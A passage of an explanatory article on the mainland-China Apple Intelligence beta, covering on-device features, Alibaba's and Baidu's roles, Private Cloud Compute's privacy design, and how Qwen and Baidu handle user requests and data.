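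At 2 bits each, 20 billion parameters would take up 5 GB. This may explain most of the difference between the 14 GB that Apple's international AI features can occupy on its latest high-end iPhones and the 8 GB on other iPhones. The first mainland features probably don't depend on the larger model, AFM 3 Core Advanced. They work on the iPhone 15 Pro, and the mainland list doesn't include the more expressive voices and more accurate dictation that Apple gives as the model's uses.

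### How we know what runs on the phone

A feature can use Apple's model without running on the iPhone, because Apple also runs larger models on its own servers, called Private Cloud Compute. In a press release on the international version, Apple (2025) wrote that "many of the models" behind Apple Intelligence run entirely on the device. The statement doesn't identify which features use those models, so each feature needs its own evidence.

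| Feature | On the iPhone? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Live Translation | Yes | Apple confirms it for the international version, ifanr reports it for the mainland |
| Clean Up in Photos | Yes | ifanr reports it |
| Basic rewriting and polishing | Yes | ifanr reports it |
| Summaries of selected text | Probably | Inference from the adapters |
| Notification summaries | Probably | Inference from the indexing that ifanr describes |
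| Photo search and memory films | Probably | The same inference |
| Mail summaries and suggested replies | Probably | Inference from the adapters |
| Summaries of recordings and calls | Probably | Inference from similar tasks |
| Genmoji | Uncertain | Apple uses a server model for it abroad |

The evidence is strongest for Live Translation. Apple states that its own models translate in Messages, FaceTime and Phone "entirely on device". ifanr reports the same arrangement for the mainland version, which could have differed. Its reviewer had to download a language pack before using the feature, which would not be necessary if all the work were done on a server.

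According to ifanr, Apple's own models handle Clean Up and basic rewriting on the iPhone. Its October article also relays Apple's assurance that the company can neither store nor access the personal data involved in on-device features. The only text task the November review mentions is basic polishing, so it's unclear whether the on-device model would also summarize a report several thousand characters long, a use DoNews suggests for Writing Tools. The model can summarize, but a very long text might exceed what it can handle on a phone.

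In the first beta, natural-language photo search, memory films and notification summaries did not work until the phone had built an index, according to ifanr, which links the delay to the system's reliance on on-device models. In photo search, an index lets the phone analyse each picture once and compare the user's description with the stored results, instead of examining thousands of photographs every time someone searches for "the dog on the beach". The wait suggests that the phone does the work itself, but a phone that builds an index could still send part of a request to a server.

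The evidence for Mail is less direct. Neither hands-on review reports testing the Mail features, and the general list from 凤凰网科技 does not specify where they run. Apple made adapters for summarizing messages and drafting brief replies, and both tasks are small enough for a phone. But Apple's server model also has adapters, so they don't establish that the Mail features run on the iPhone.

Genmoji is the feature whose location is hardest to determine, because it needs an image model rather than the language model described above. In the third generation of Apple's models, it runs on an image model called ADM 3 Cloud, on Apple's servers. The mainland version leaves out the newer Apple Intelligence features, so it may use an older image model on the phone, but it could also use a server. APPSO's Genmoji examples, which include a computer monitor weeping after a tenth round of changes to a project,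 only show what a user might ask for.

TechNode, citing the Chinese site IT Home, reported that code in the fifth beta of iOS 27 contained messages about a mainland version of Apple Intelligence. According to these messages, the phone would process requests itself and would not send them to Apple or to the local company supplying a required security mechanism. This is some general evidence of on-device processing, but the messages come from unfinished software and don't list any features. If they apply to every feature except the Qwen extension, they cover Genmoji and Mail too. Trying each feature in airplane mode would be a better test, but neither ifanr nor APPSO reports having done that.

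### Tests of the on-device features

The update to the first beta was about 12 GB, and ifanr's reviewer warned readers to free up plenty of storage before installing it. That figure includes the rest of the operating system, so it is a poor guide to the size of the models. Indexing then took one to two days by ifanr's estimate, so a failed photo search on the first evening would be weak evidence of how well the search works.

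Live Translation impressed the reviewer most. Each language pack was about 2 GB, more than twice the estimate above for the compressed language model. The pack may include speech recognition and a synthetic voice as well as translation, since users hear the translation spoken aloud on phone calls. In everyday conversation the delay was under a second, and the reviewer found the translation accurate enough for a fluent exchange with a foreigner. The review doesn't name the languages or give an error count. It also doesn't cover technical vocabulary, strong accents or noisy streets, which tend to make translation harder.

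The delay is consistent with on-device processing, which doesn't have to wait for a distant server, but a fast server could achieve the same delay. For face-to-face conversations, the feature also works through AirPods 4 with noise cancellation, AirPods Pro 2 and later models, according to 凤凰网科技. ifanr reports that iPhone users can exchange translated texts in Messages with people on Android phones through SMS or its successor, RCS.

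Clean Up worked well when the unwanted person or object was far from the camera, had a clear outline and stood against a plain background. The picture lost little quality, and the file shrank by only about 0.2 MB. But with large areas of grass and a cobblestone path, Clean Up left a blurred, low-resolution patch against the sharp picture around it.

When Clean Up removes a tourist from in front of a blue sky, it only has to continue the blue. If the tourist is in front of a cobblestone path, the model has to invent stones that the camera never recorded, with the right size, direction and lighting. The small change in file size is less useful as a measurement than it looks, because a blurred patch can ruin a large photograph without changing its file size much. Someone tidying up holiday photos should get good results removing distant passers-by from a beach, and worse ones removing a friend's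 bag from a lawn.

ifanr was less impressed by the text features. It judged the summaries and lists of key points to be about as good as those of most chatbots. For a 3-billion-parameter model, that is not a bad result. Large chatbots know far more, but a summary depends on the text in front of the model. The review does not say which texts it used, though, and a missing "not" in the summary of a contract would matter much more than a slightly awkward phrase. The model's handling of Chinese deserves a separate test, because ifanr's reviewer had wondered beforehand whether writing tools developed abroad would suit Chinese at all, and the stiff rewriting of a reminder about a late proposal was the only example given.

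The amount of arithmetic helps explain why APPSO's iPhone 16 Pro became noticeably warm. A 3-billion-parameter model performs roughly 3 billion multiplications for each word or word fragment it reads or writes. Reading a text of 2,000 fragments therefore takes about 6 trillion multiplications before the model begins the summary. Apple reduces this to just under 4 trillion by having the last layers reuse earlier results.

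Indexing may have added to the heat. APPSO published its findings on the day the beta came out, when the phone was probably still indexing the photo library in the background. If so, the phone should run cooler after a day or two. Phones slow their chips down when they get too warm, but APPSO did not report any slowdown or a temperature. Nobody has published comparable measurements for the later betas.

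### The China-only model and Alibaba's help

It is less clear whether the model on mainland iPhones is entirely Apple's work. ifanr credits the adapted model to Apple alone, but Constantin says Alibaba helped train a China-only model.

Her statement links to an earlier article on the same site, The Next Web's *Apple trained its own AI model for China*. That article relies on Reuters' *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba’s support*, published on 14 August 2026. Three unnamed people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Apple had trained a large language model specifically for China, developed in partnership with Alibaba and trained with its support. Apple and Alibaba did not respond to requests for comment.

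The Reuters report doesn't say what Alibaba's support consisted of, how large the model is, or whether it runs on the phone or on a server. Reuters added that the model's role alongside third-party Chinese models was not immediately clear. Three sources make it fairly likely that the model exists and that Alibaba contributed something. It is reasonable to infer that this is the same model ifanr describes on the iPhone, since both accounts concern an Apple model made for mainland China.

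The Next Web claimed more than its source. Its headline says that Apple "handed the brain to Alibaba", and the article says that the China-only model will power Apple Intelligence on the iPhone, iPad, Mac and Vision Pro, but the Reuters sentence about those devices refers to Qwen. The Next Web also describes the assistant as powered by Chinese companies, but Siri answered simple questions without Qwen in ifanr's test. The article contains no new evidence about the training.

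Alibaba could have helped in several ways, with very different consequences for what is on the phone.

The model on the iPhone appears to be Apple's own, not Qwen under Apple's name. Reuters' sources describe a model that Apple trained, and the phone permits list Apple Intelligence and Qwen separately, with a registration number for each. Size would not prevent the iPhone from running Qwen, because Alibaba also makes small models such as Qwen-2.5-3B and Qwen-3-4B. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports that Apple's 3-billion-parameter model did better than the first and about as well as the second. Apple could also have started from a small Qwen model and trained it further, but no source reports that.

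**Training on Qwen's outputs.** In distillation, developers train one model to imitate the outputs of another, usually larger one. Apple already does this with its own models. It built a larger "teacher" for its 2025 on-device model and trained the small model to imitate it during the last tenth of the small model's main training. Apple could have used Qwen as a teacher for Chinese. The finished model would then have reproduced some patterns in Qwen's outputs, perhaps including the avoidance of certain subjects, but it would run without Qwen.

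Apple has accepted this kind of help from Google, and says the two companies collaborated on the third generation of its models. According to MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced*, Apple trained the server models and then refined them with data from Google's most advanced models, so they are not Google's Gemini models under another name. If Alibaba played a similar part in China, "Apple's own model" and "trained with Alibaba's support" would both be accurate.

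**Providing data.** Alibaba might have contributed Chinese text, example questions with good answers, or people to grade the results. Apple had room to improve its Chinese training data. In one late stage of training in 2025, it raised the share of text in languages other than English from 8% to 30%, but Chinese was only one of more than a dozen languages in that share. A model for the mainland can concentrate on Chinese and English. Data from Alibaba would affect what the model knows and how it writes, but Alibaba would have no role when someone uses the model.

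A filter is a separate program that checks a model's input or output. According to BGR, Bloomberg reported in February 2025 that Alibaba would censor the AI's output. The security mechanism in the iOS 27 beta code may be a filter like this. Such a filter wouldn't change the model's parameters, so it doesn't match what Reuters' sources describe, although Apple could have used the filter's decisions as training examples.

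The earlier reports don't show which of these happened. In February 2025, AppleInsider cited a report by The Information that Apple and Alibaba had submitted "co-developed" AI features for approval. "Features" could mean anything from a filter to the Qwen buttons. Alibaba's statement of July 2026, as quoted in Daring Fireball's *Apple Intelligence OK'd to Launch in China* (2026), mentions access to Qwen for generating text and images, but not the training of Apple's model. Alibaba would have had a commercial reason to advertise a role in that training, but an agreement with Apple might have prevented it.

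"Trained with support" best fits training on Qwen's answers or Alibaba's data, but it could also mean something more mundane, such as the use of computing power in Alibaba's data centres. In each case, Alibaba's contribution ended before the model reached the phone. An iPhone in Shanghai doesn't need to contact Alibaba to summarize a notification, though some of the model's ability in Chinese may well come from Alibaba.

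## Apple's servers, Alibaba's cloud and who can read a request

Outside China, when a request needs a larger model than an iPhone can run, the phone sends it to Private Cloud Compute (PCC), servers designed so that Apple's staff can't read or keep what users send. The first mainland release probably doesn't use PCC, although Apple does not appear to have said so. When users in China need a larger model, they can send the request to Qwen on Alibaba's servers. Alibaba promises not to train its models on these requests, but does not say in its announcement how long it keeps them.

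### How Private Cloud Compute protects a request

Ordinary encryption protects a message on its way to a server. The server then has to decrypt the message before a model can work on it, and at that point the company running the server can usually copy it into a log, show it to an employee or hand it to the police. Apple designed PCC to prevent this, and the protection starts before the phone sends anything:

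1. The phone finds that a task needs more computing power than it has.
2. Servers that are free each provide a signed statement of the software they are running, along with a public key. Anyone can use the key to encrypt a message, but only that server can decrypt it.
3. The phone checks the statement against a public list of the software Apple has released for PCC. If the software isn't on the list, the phone doesn't send the request.
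4. The phone encrypts the request for the servers that passed the check. It sends the request through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
5. A server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

The software check relies on hashes, which are short codes calculated from files. Changing even one character of a file produces a different hash. Suppose an Apple engineer added a line that saved every request to a disk. The server's security hardware would report the altered software's new hash, and phones would not send that server anything. Apple could get around this by adding the altered software to the public list, but outside researchers could then examine it, and nobody could remove the entry without being noticed.

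Apple states in its privacy notice for Apple Intelligence that PCC uses the data only to fulfil the request and retains nothing afterwards. The servers have no permanent storage for user data, and restarting one destroys the key to anything it had temporarily written to disk. They also lack the tools that administrators normally use to log in and inspect a system. In its security guide for PCC, which ConductAtlas captured in August 2026, Apple rules out "privileged interfaces" that might let maintenance staff bypass the privacy guarantees. Apple may still record a request's approximate size, which feature made it and how long it took.

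Outsiders can inspect much of this. Apple publishes the server software, lets researchers run a copy on a Mac, and pays rewards for reports of serious flaws. Inspection is more likely to reveal a software mistake than a tampered chip, so users still have to trust Apple and its suppliers about the hardware.

Google became one of those suppliers this year. In June, Apple AI executive Amar Subramanya said the company had worked with Google and Nvidia to extend PCC to Nvidia chips in Google's cloud while keeping Apple's privacy protections, according to 快科技's *苹果确认采用英伟达GPU 顶级云端AI部署在谷歌云* (2026).

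### Which features use it abroad

Apple's privacy notice gives Image Playground as an example of a feature that uses PCC. The phone sends the user's description, and a model on the server creates the picture. Notifications are sorted by priority on the phone. Siri AI uses both the phone's models and the cloud. *Apple Intelligence Turns To Alibaba's Qwen In China* (Saleem, 2026) describes a component that gathers the data a question needs and then chooses between them.

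Genmoji's newest image model runs on Apple's servers, but some suggested Genmoji are pictures that Apple made in advance. The phone fetches these through private information retrieval, a technique that hides from the server which picture is being requested. In a simple version with four pictures, the phone requests the third by sending the numbers 0, 0, 1 and 0, each encrypted. The server multiplies each picture by its encrypted number and adds up the results. The other three pictures become zero, leaving only the third, but the server can't identify which picture remains because it never decrypts the numbers.

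Users outside China can keep a log of the requests their phone sends to PCC and to any outside services they have enabled, such as ChatGPT. They can turn it on under Settings > Privacy & Security > Apple Intelligence & PCC Report and later export it as a file.

### Does the mainland version use Apple's servers?

Apple's privacy notice, dated 14 September 2026, mentions neither China nor Qwen. In the October announcement, as quoted in 澎湃新闻's *苹果智能11月4日起对国行iOS用户开放测试，12月正式推出* (2026), Apple says that generative models it built power the features. This statement doesn't specify whether the models run on phones or servers.

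Reports from China suggest that Apple's servers are not involved. ifanr describes two layers, with Apple's models on the phone and Qwen in the cloud, and mentions no Apple servers. *国行苹果AI测试* (2026), a short report from the Chinese edition of Forbes (福布斯中文网), also describes a combination of Apple's on-device model and Qwen. Code in a test version of iOS 27 contained messages stating that the phone would not send requests to Apple.

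The July registration is further evidence. The regulator's list was for AI services that run on phones, and Apple's entry gives Apple phones as the place of use, according to 澎湃新闻's *独家｜库克：首批苹果智能核心功能已在华获批，10月底推测试版* (2026). A registration for an on-device service would not obviously cover a large model in a data centre. This is an inference, and Apple may have permissions that are not on the list.

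MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) makes the most direct statement, reporting that cloud requests go through local Chinese servers "rather than Apple's Private Cloud Compute" (PCC), but it gives no source. This may mean only that Qwen requests go to Alibaba, which is true but doesn't rule out PCC for other requests. The article also credits Qwen and Baidu with Clean Up, which ifanr says runs entirely on the phone, so it isn't reliable on which company handles which feature.

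*苹果AI接入阿里千问隐私怎么保？* (数码探索家, 2026) claimed the opposite in August: that on-device processing and private cloud computing together protect users in China. The article was self-published a day after Apple's short-lived Mac guide appeared, and it wrongly treated the Qwen link as already launched. Its claim may have been copied from Apple's description of the international version.

A third possibility is that Apple runs its own large models on another company's servers in China. In 2025, BGR expected the server features to rely on Guizhou-Cloud Big Data (GCBD), the state-owned company that operates iCloud in mainland China. None of the reports on the October announcement mention such an arrangement for Apple Intelligence.

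The first release therefore probably works without PCC. Genmoji is the most likely exception, since the version outside China uses a server model. A tester with the mainland beta could turn on the PCC report, make a few Genmoji and export the file. A PCC entry would show that the mainland version uses Apple's servers, while an empty file would be good evidence that Genmoji, at least, does not.

Even if Apple brings PCC to China, Qwen probably won't run inside it. Saleem speculated in July that Apple would reserve that level of integration for its own models. The sign-in and the request history in Alibaba's app also suggest that Alibaba handles Qwen requests on its own systems.

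### What the first release leaves out

If the mainland version has no Apple servers, that may explain some of the missing features, but others may be missing because Apple doesn't yet have approval. The table compares the two explanations.

| Missing from the first release | Where it runs abroad | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Siri AI | On the device and on servers | Approval, according to Apple; servers may add to the difficulty |
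| Image Playground | PCC | Unclear; servers are a plausible reason |
| More expressive voices and more accurate dictation | On the newest iPhones | Probably approval, since the model runs on the phone |
| The whole feature set on iPad, Mac and Vision Pro | On the device and on servers | Approval, according to Apple |

The Mac is the clearest case because it can run the same small models as an iPhone and usually has more memory for them. If a lack of servers were the only obstacle, Apple could have released Clean Up and live translation on the Mac in December too. Apple gives missing approvals as the reason it did not.

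Apple lists the new voices and better dictation as uses of its 20-billion-parameter model, which runs on the phone, so a lack of servers can't easily explain why mainland users don't get them. Apple's general explanation for holding back its newer features is that it is still working through regulatory requirements. In October, Tim Cook told 澎湃新闻 that the approval covered the first "core features", and the newspaper reported that Siri AI was not among them.

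Both explanations may apply to Siri AI. Lovejoy writes in *Apple reveals how Siri AI features work in China* that in most countries Siri AI runs on PCC or on servers that Google dedicates to Apple. Google has no cloud data centres in mainland China, so Apple would have to send personal requests abroad or find servers in the country, and either would probably make approval harder. Factors other than servers can also delay Siri AI, since Apple held it back from iPhones in the European Union, where PCC was already available.

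Servers are a better explanation for Image Playground, because the current version depends on PCC for its pictures. But the original 2024 version made them on the phone, so Apple could perhaps have offered that one. Mainland users are also getting Genmoji, even though it too depends on a server model abroad. Users can make AI pictures with Compose with Qwen, so the absence of Image Playground does not mean that Chinese regulators object to such pictures in general. One guess is that Apple saw little point in getting a second image generator approved.

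### What Apple and Alibaba promise about Qwen requests

Alibaba set out its terms on 31 October, the day of Apple's announcement. 凤凰网科技's *阿里巴巴：千问将进入iPhone的Siri和写作工具，用户数据不用于训练* (2026) reports that users can choose whether to enable Qwen, when to use it and what to share. The system asks for permission before it sends a question, document or picture. Alibaba will not use the requests or Qwen's replies to train its models.

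Apple had described the training rule more broadly in August. In a guide that it briefly posted for Mac users, it said Alibaba could not use submitted material to "train or improve" its models, according to MacRumors's summary. That wording seems to forbid Alibaba's engineers from reading failed requests to find out where Qwen goes wrong, even if no model ever trains on those requests. Alibaba's October promise, as reported, would allow it. The two companies may have a contract that settles the point, but they haven't published one.

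Users who sign in through Apple can hide their email address from Alibaba, which makes it harder to connect a Qwen account with the same person's accounts elsewhere. Hiding the address does not hide the content of a request, so if someone uploads a tenancy agreement, Alibaba receives the tenant's name and address along with the question about it.

Users who sign in with a Qwen account can also see their earlier requests in the Qwen app. Judging by how such histories normally work, Alibaba almost certainly stores the Siri requests that appear there, at least for a time, rather than deleting them after the answer as PCC does.

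Apple has published much more detail about ChatGPT than about Qwen, which takes over ChatGPT's role in China. The table uses Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy* notice, dated December 2025. The terms in it are not Qwen's, but they show which questions Apple has answered for a similar service.

| | PCC | ChatGPT without an account | ChatGPT, signed in | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the operator keep the content? | No | No, unless the law requires it | It may | Not stated, but a history appears in the Qwen app |
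| Does it train models on the content? | No | No | It may | No |
| Does it see the user's internet address? | No | No | No | Not stated |

Qwen seems to have one advantage over ChatGPT for users who sign in. Once users connect a ChatGPT account, OpenAI's own policies apply, and OpenAI may log their requests and train on them. Alibaba's promise not to train on requests seems to cover everyone who uses Qwen through Apple Intelligence, including people with a Qwen account. But ChatGPT users, apparently unlike Qwen users, can avoid most of these risks by not signing in.

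The ChatGPT extension also sends the time zone, country, device type, language and the feature in use with each request. OpenAI receives an approximate location but not the exact IP address. Qwen probably receives something similar, because a server needs some of this information to give a useful answer, but neither Apple nor Alibaba has published a list.

### Retention and Chinese law

Alibaba's servers have to decrypt a request before Qwen can answer it, so Alibaba can technically read it. The company hasn't described the internal rules that determine whether its staff ever do. Users also don't know how long Alibaba keeps a request, whether deleting it from the app deletes every copy, or whether requests from people who signed in through Apple are also saved in a history.

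China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to assist police and state security investigations and to keep network logs for at least six months. These logs don't have to include the text of requests. But if Alibaba has kept the text, the authorities can ask for it, whatever the company has promised about training. Retention therefore matters more than training to a user who is worried about the government, because a company can't hand over text it no longer has.

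In the self-published article *苹果AI国行采用端云协同，数据境内闭环合规*, 老铁说股 (2026) writes that complex tasks go to Alibaba's cloud servers in mainland China and that the data stays in the country, so readers can use the features without worry. The article cites no source. The location is plausible for a Chinese company serving Chinese users, but it gives them little reason not to worry about the Chinese authorities, because keeping data in the mainland puts it out of reach of foreign courts but not Chinese ones.

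Apple faced this problem before, when it moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to the mainland. Guizhou-Cloud Big Data (GCBD) gained physical control of the servers, and requests for data went to GCBD instead of Apple, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple Stores iCloud Data on China's Government Servers*. Apple said it had argued against the rules and lost, and that closing the service would have been worse for users' privacy. IBTimes UK adds that no evidence has emerged of the Chinese government using the encryption keys to access users' data. The case shows that a local operator can end up answering official requests, but not how often such requests are made or granted.

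Lovejoy goes further, arguing that China allows only Chinese models, probably so that the government can monitor their use, and that privacy protections like PCC's are therefore unlikely. His claim about Chinese models is too strong, since Apple's own model is also on the regulator's list. He also treats the need for a Qwen account as a sign of weaker protections, but by itself this is modest evidence, because people sign in to ChatGPT as well. His conclusion about Qwen still looks right, because neither Apple nor Alibaba claims that Qwen requests get PCC's protections.

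### Objections in the United States

In the spring of 2025, US lawmakers raised the reverse concern, warning that the partnership could help China develop its AI by using personal data from US citizens, according to iDrop News' *Apple to Launch Apple Intelligence in China amid US Concerns*. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a senior member of the House Intelligence Committee, was among the critics. 9to5Mac described the objections as national security concerns and noted that preparations for the launch seemed to be going ahead anyway.

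Neither Apple nor Alibaba appears to have answered the lawmakers directly. The ban on training, which the companies announced more than a year later, would meet the main objection if Alibaba keeps to it, but outsiders cannot check whether it does. Researchers can examine the software that runs on PCC, but Alibaba offers nothing comparable for Qwen's servers.

Few Americans will use the extension, because an American iPhone with a US account keeps the international version even in Shanghai. A visitor who signs out of that account while in China should get the mainland version. ifanr reported this rule in October, and its *国行苹果 AI 现身官网* (2026) shows that Apple's withdrawn Mac guide also contained it.

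Americans' data can also reach Alibaba through other people. A buyer in Shenzhen who asks Qwen about a contract from a supplier in Ohio sends Alibaba the supplier's name, prices and signature. The phone asks for the buyer's permission but not the supplier's. The same is true of ChatGPT and any other service that reads documents in the cloud.

### Four requests, from the phone to the server

Clean Up, which can remove a passer-by from a photo, runs on the iPhone with Apple's model and apparently sends nothing to anyone. Apple says it can't access the personal data involved, but no reviewer has independently confirmed that Clean Up sends nothing. If the user stores photos in iCloud with a mainland account, the edited picture goes to servers that GCBD runs, as any other photo would.

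When a user wants to soften an angry email, who can read the draft depends on which button they tap. The friendly tone in Writing Tools uses Apple's model, which probably does this kind of basic rewriting on the phone. If so, the draft stays there until the user sends it, though this is less certain for a very long email. With Compose with Qwen, Alibaba receives the user's instructions and perhaps the draft as well, but nobody has reported exactly what Compose sends. Apple's notice for ChatGPT allows for sending the contents of a document along with the request. If Qwen works the same way, a complaint about a manager could reach Alibaba with the manager's name in it.

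Siri first tries to answer a request for a four-day itinerary, then asks to pass it to Qwen. If the user refuses, Alibaba should receive nothing. If the user agrees, Alibaba gets the question, including the destination and dates, and can link it to the account. Apple may also collect information about the request. Outside China, it does this for Siri requests that go to ChatGPT, without tying the information to the user's Apple account, but it hasn't explained what it does for Qwen. Users who go on to book a hotel or a car in the Qwen app also give their details to the companies that provide them. The extension's rules on permission and training may not cover what people type in the app, where Alibaba's ordinary terms presumably apply.

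Someone who points the camera at a jar of face cream and chooses Ask Qwen sends Alibaba a picture and a question. The picture may also show a prescription with a name on it on a bathroom shelf, or other customers' faces in a shop. It isn't known whether the phone crops the picture or removes hidden data, such as its location, before sending it. Choosing Search instead sends the picture to Baidu by default. If the mainland version includes Apple's exportable log, and the log records Qwen requests as it does ChatGPT requests, users will be able to see which requests went to Alibaba.

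## What Baidu and third-party apps do

Baidu supplies the default image search in the mainland version of Visual Intelligence. In the November beta, users can point the camera at something and tap Search to send the picture to Baidu, or Ask to send it to Qwen. Other apps on the phone, such as the shopping app Dewu (得物), can also supply search results. Testers have not reported Baidu anywhere else in Apple Intelligence, although reports since 2025 have described a larger role that includes Siri.

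### Searching for a picture and asking about it

When a user points an iPhone at an object and taps Search, ifanr reports that Baidu's visual model finds similar pictures that are already searchable on Baidu. For a jar of face cream, the results might include the same jar on a shop's website, where the user can find its name and price.

Image search usually works by turning each picture into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar numbers. Baidu hasn't published the method it uses for Apple, but Apple's *Best practices for integrating visual intelligence in your app* (2026), a talk for developers, explains a small version. Apple calls the list of numbers a feature print. A real one has hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the principle:

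| Picture | Numbers | Distance from the user's photo |
|---|---|---|
| The user's photo of the jar | 0.9, 0.1, 0.4 | 0 |
| The same jar on a shop's website | 0.8, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.14 |
| Another brand's jar | 0.6, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.50 |
| A running shoe | 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 | 1.15 |

To get the distance between two pictures, the software subtracts one's numbers from the other's, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. Apple's sample code discards pictures with a distance above 1.0, then returns up to ten of the rest, closest first. Here it would show the shop's picture, then the other brand's jar, and leave out the shoe.

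This kind of search can find the jar without interpreting a question about it. If the user taps Ask to find out what the main ingredients do, Qwen has to recognize the product or read the label, then write an answer. The ingredients may well be listed on the back of the jar, out of the camera's view, in which case Qwen would have to rely on what it learned about the product in training.

Mistakes are also easier to notice in Search, because the user can compare the pictures and see that Baidu has returned the wrong jar. If Qwen names an ingredient that isn't in the cream, its answer looks the same as a correct one. To check for a particular ingredient, a user may do better to find the product with Search and read the ingredient list on the manufacturer's website.

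Alibaba's promise not to train its models on users' requests applies to Qwen. The reports on Apple's announcement don't mention a similar promise for pictures sent to Baidu, and neither hands-on review describes a permission prompt before a search.

### Why Apple needed a Chinese image search

Baidu fills the role in China that Google fills abroad. The comparison below is based on Apple's description of the international version in a September press release (Apple, 2025).

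| What the user wants | International version, September 2025 | Mainland beta, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An answer to a question about a picture | ChatGPT | Qwen |
| Similar pictures from the web | Google | Baidu |
| Matching items in an app | eBay, Poshmark, Etsy and others | Dewu, Guitar Wiz and possibly others |

The version Apple switched on by mistake in March 2026 still used Google's reverse image search. China bans Google, as MacRumors points out, so the search would have failed for most people there. Apple could have removed the Search button, but then the mainland version would have lost one of the main uses of Visual Intelligence.

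Qwen alone would not have been a full replacement, because a model that can describe a shoe may not be able to identify which shops have it today. That requires an up-to-date index of pictures and the web pages they appear on, which Baidu already has for its own search engine.

Apple's preparations were visible by June in the second beta of iOS 27. The website One Jailbreak compared it with the first beta and found a new component called SearchPartnerInferenceProvider, which contained the words "Baidu Visual Search", according to IT之家's *苹果iOS 27 Beta 2固件代码曝光，百度视觉搜索组件现身* (2026). Baidu was the only partner named in the code. One Jailbreak thought Apple was building a general system that could use different search companies in different regions, which fits the pairing of Google abroad with Baidu in China.

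### The larger role in earlier reports

In 2025, BGR wrote that Baidu would manage Visual Intelligence and search. Early that year, the technology news site The Information had reported that Apple was still developing AI search and Siri features with Baidu, even after taking on Alibaba as a partner. The Fly's *Apple still working with Baidu on AI, Siri features, The Information reports* summarizes that report for investors.

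On 15 July 2026, the day the regulator announced Apple's registration, a Baidu representative told the South China Morning Post that Baidu was working with Apple on AI features for Apple Intelligence in China. Daring Fireball, which relays the newspaper's report, gives no further details.

The same day, the Chinese financial newspaper STAR Market Daily (科创板日报), citing unnamed sources, reported in *百度为苹果智能提供AI搜索功能* (2026) that Baidu was developing an AI search feature that could handle images and text, and would upgrade the Chinese version of Siri. TechNode gave nearly the same account in English and expected the features in the autumn. On 15 October, *苹果AI国内采用双合作伙伴* (2026), from the business site TMTPost (钛媒体), still reported that Apple would build Baidu's services into Siri and Visual Intelligence.

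Only part of this has appeared:

| Reported role for Baidu | Who reported it | In the November beta |
|---|---|---|
| Image search | BGR, STAR Market Daily, TechNode | Yes, as the default |
| Visual Intelligence as a whole | BGR | No, because Ask uses Qwen |
| AI search that also handles text | STAR Market Daily, TechNode | Not seen |
| A better Siri | The Fly, STAR Market Daily, TechNode, TMTPost | No Baidu contribution seen |

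The four reports of a role in Siri are probably not independent, so together they are weaker evidence than they may seem. The July accounts closely resemble each other and The Information's report from the year before, so they could all be based on the same plan. TMTPost says the code in the second iOS 27 beta confirms its information, but "Baidu Visual Search" supports the claim about Visual Intelligence and is not evidence about Siri.

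*苹果智能入华，阿里百度赢麻* (2026), a commentary by the Chinese business publication 字母榜, cites unnamed foreign media as saying that Qwen does about 65% of the tasks and Baidu's Ernie model about 35%. This is not a usable estimate of Baidu's part in the first release, because it leaves no share for Apple's own models, which handle Clean Up, live translation and ordinary rewriting. The article also doesn't explain what counts as a task.

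ChannelNews noted in July that the companies had not revealed how they would divide the work. Neither Apple nor Baidu appears to have explained since why the beta uses Baidu for less than the reports described. On the day of Apple's October announcement, ifanr wrote that Baidu is a listed partner but mainly contributes image search, while Qwen interprets and writes text.

One possible explanation is that Baidu's work on Siri belongs to Siri AI, which Apple left out of the first release. Another is that Apple dropped the wider plan and the July reports repeated outdated information. The phone permits are weak evidence that Baidu has a small role for now, since they list AI models from Apple and Alibaba but none from Baidu. They don't rule out Baidu's involvement in a later version.

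Baidu could also be providing web search for Siri without testers noticing. Siri may need facts from the web when it answers everyday questions without Qwen, and neither review identifies where such facts came from. Providing web search would be a much smaller contribution than the improved Siri in the July reports, but "working on Siri" could describe either.

### Other apps in the search list

The ifanr reviewer could choose search services other than Baidu. Dewu appeared in the list because it was installed on the phone, and it returned similar items on sale in its own shop. DoNews reports the same from APPSO's test. The list on ifanr's phone also included Guitar Wiz, an app for looking up guitar chords.

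ifanr guessed that Apple had opened an interface to outside developers, and it had. According to Apple's *Visual Intelligence*, the documentation for that interface, apps have been able to use it since iOS 26, which came out more than a year before the mainland beta. The documentation describes it as a general feature for apps, with no mention of a special arrangement for China.

An app joins the list and answers a search in these steps:

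1. The developer describes the kinds of item the app can return, such as shoes or record albums.
2. The user takes a picture with Visual Intelligence, taps Search and chooses the app.
3. The iPhone gives the app the picture, along with labels for what it shows.
4. The app looks for matches in its own catalogue, either on the phone or on a server.
5. Visual Intelligence displays the matches, each with a small picture and about three lines of text.
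6. The user taps a match to open it in the app, or taps "More results" to continue searching there.

Apple's *SemanticContentDescriptor* lists the labels and the picture as the information an app can read in step 3. The developer decides how to use them, and the results don't have to look like the picture. In Apple's example, a music app compares a photo of an album cover with the covers in its catalogue, then uses the artist's name to find concerts nearby. Guitar Wiz could work similarly, perhaps by recognizing a chord diagram in a songbook and showing how to play it, but ifanr doesn't describe what picture the app needs.

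The model used therefore depends on the app. Developers can use Apple's ready-made model to compare pictures on the iPhone, or run their own on a server. Neither review reports which method Dewu uses. A shop with a large and changing catalogue would probably need a server, in which case Dewu, rather than Baidu, would receive the user's photo.

The iPhone orders the apps based on which ones are available on it, so two people with the same iPhone model may see different lists. Baidu seems to be built in, since its name appears in Apple's code and the reviews describe it as the default. Dewu and Guitar Wiz appeared because the reviewer had installed them.

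Alibaba's shopping app, Taobao, was apparently not on the list, because ifanr wrote that it was looking forward to seeing Taobao and the social media app Xiaohongshu join. If Taobao joins, Alibaba will handle some searches as well as questions in Visual Intelligence. A user could then ask Qwen what style a lamp is and search Taobao for one like it. The Taobao search would still be a separate service that does not need Qwen.

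### Why Apple chose Alibaba

Baidu was an early favourite for a much larger role. Reports in 2024 said that Apple had approached it about bringing AI features to iPhones in China (Fortune, 2025). By December there were signs of trouble, according to a report relayed by MacRumors' *Apple Struggling to Adapt Apple Intelligence for China* (2024).

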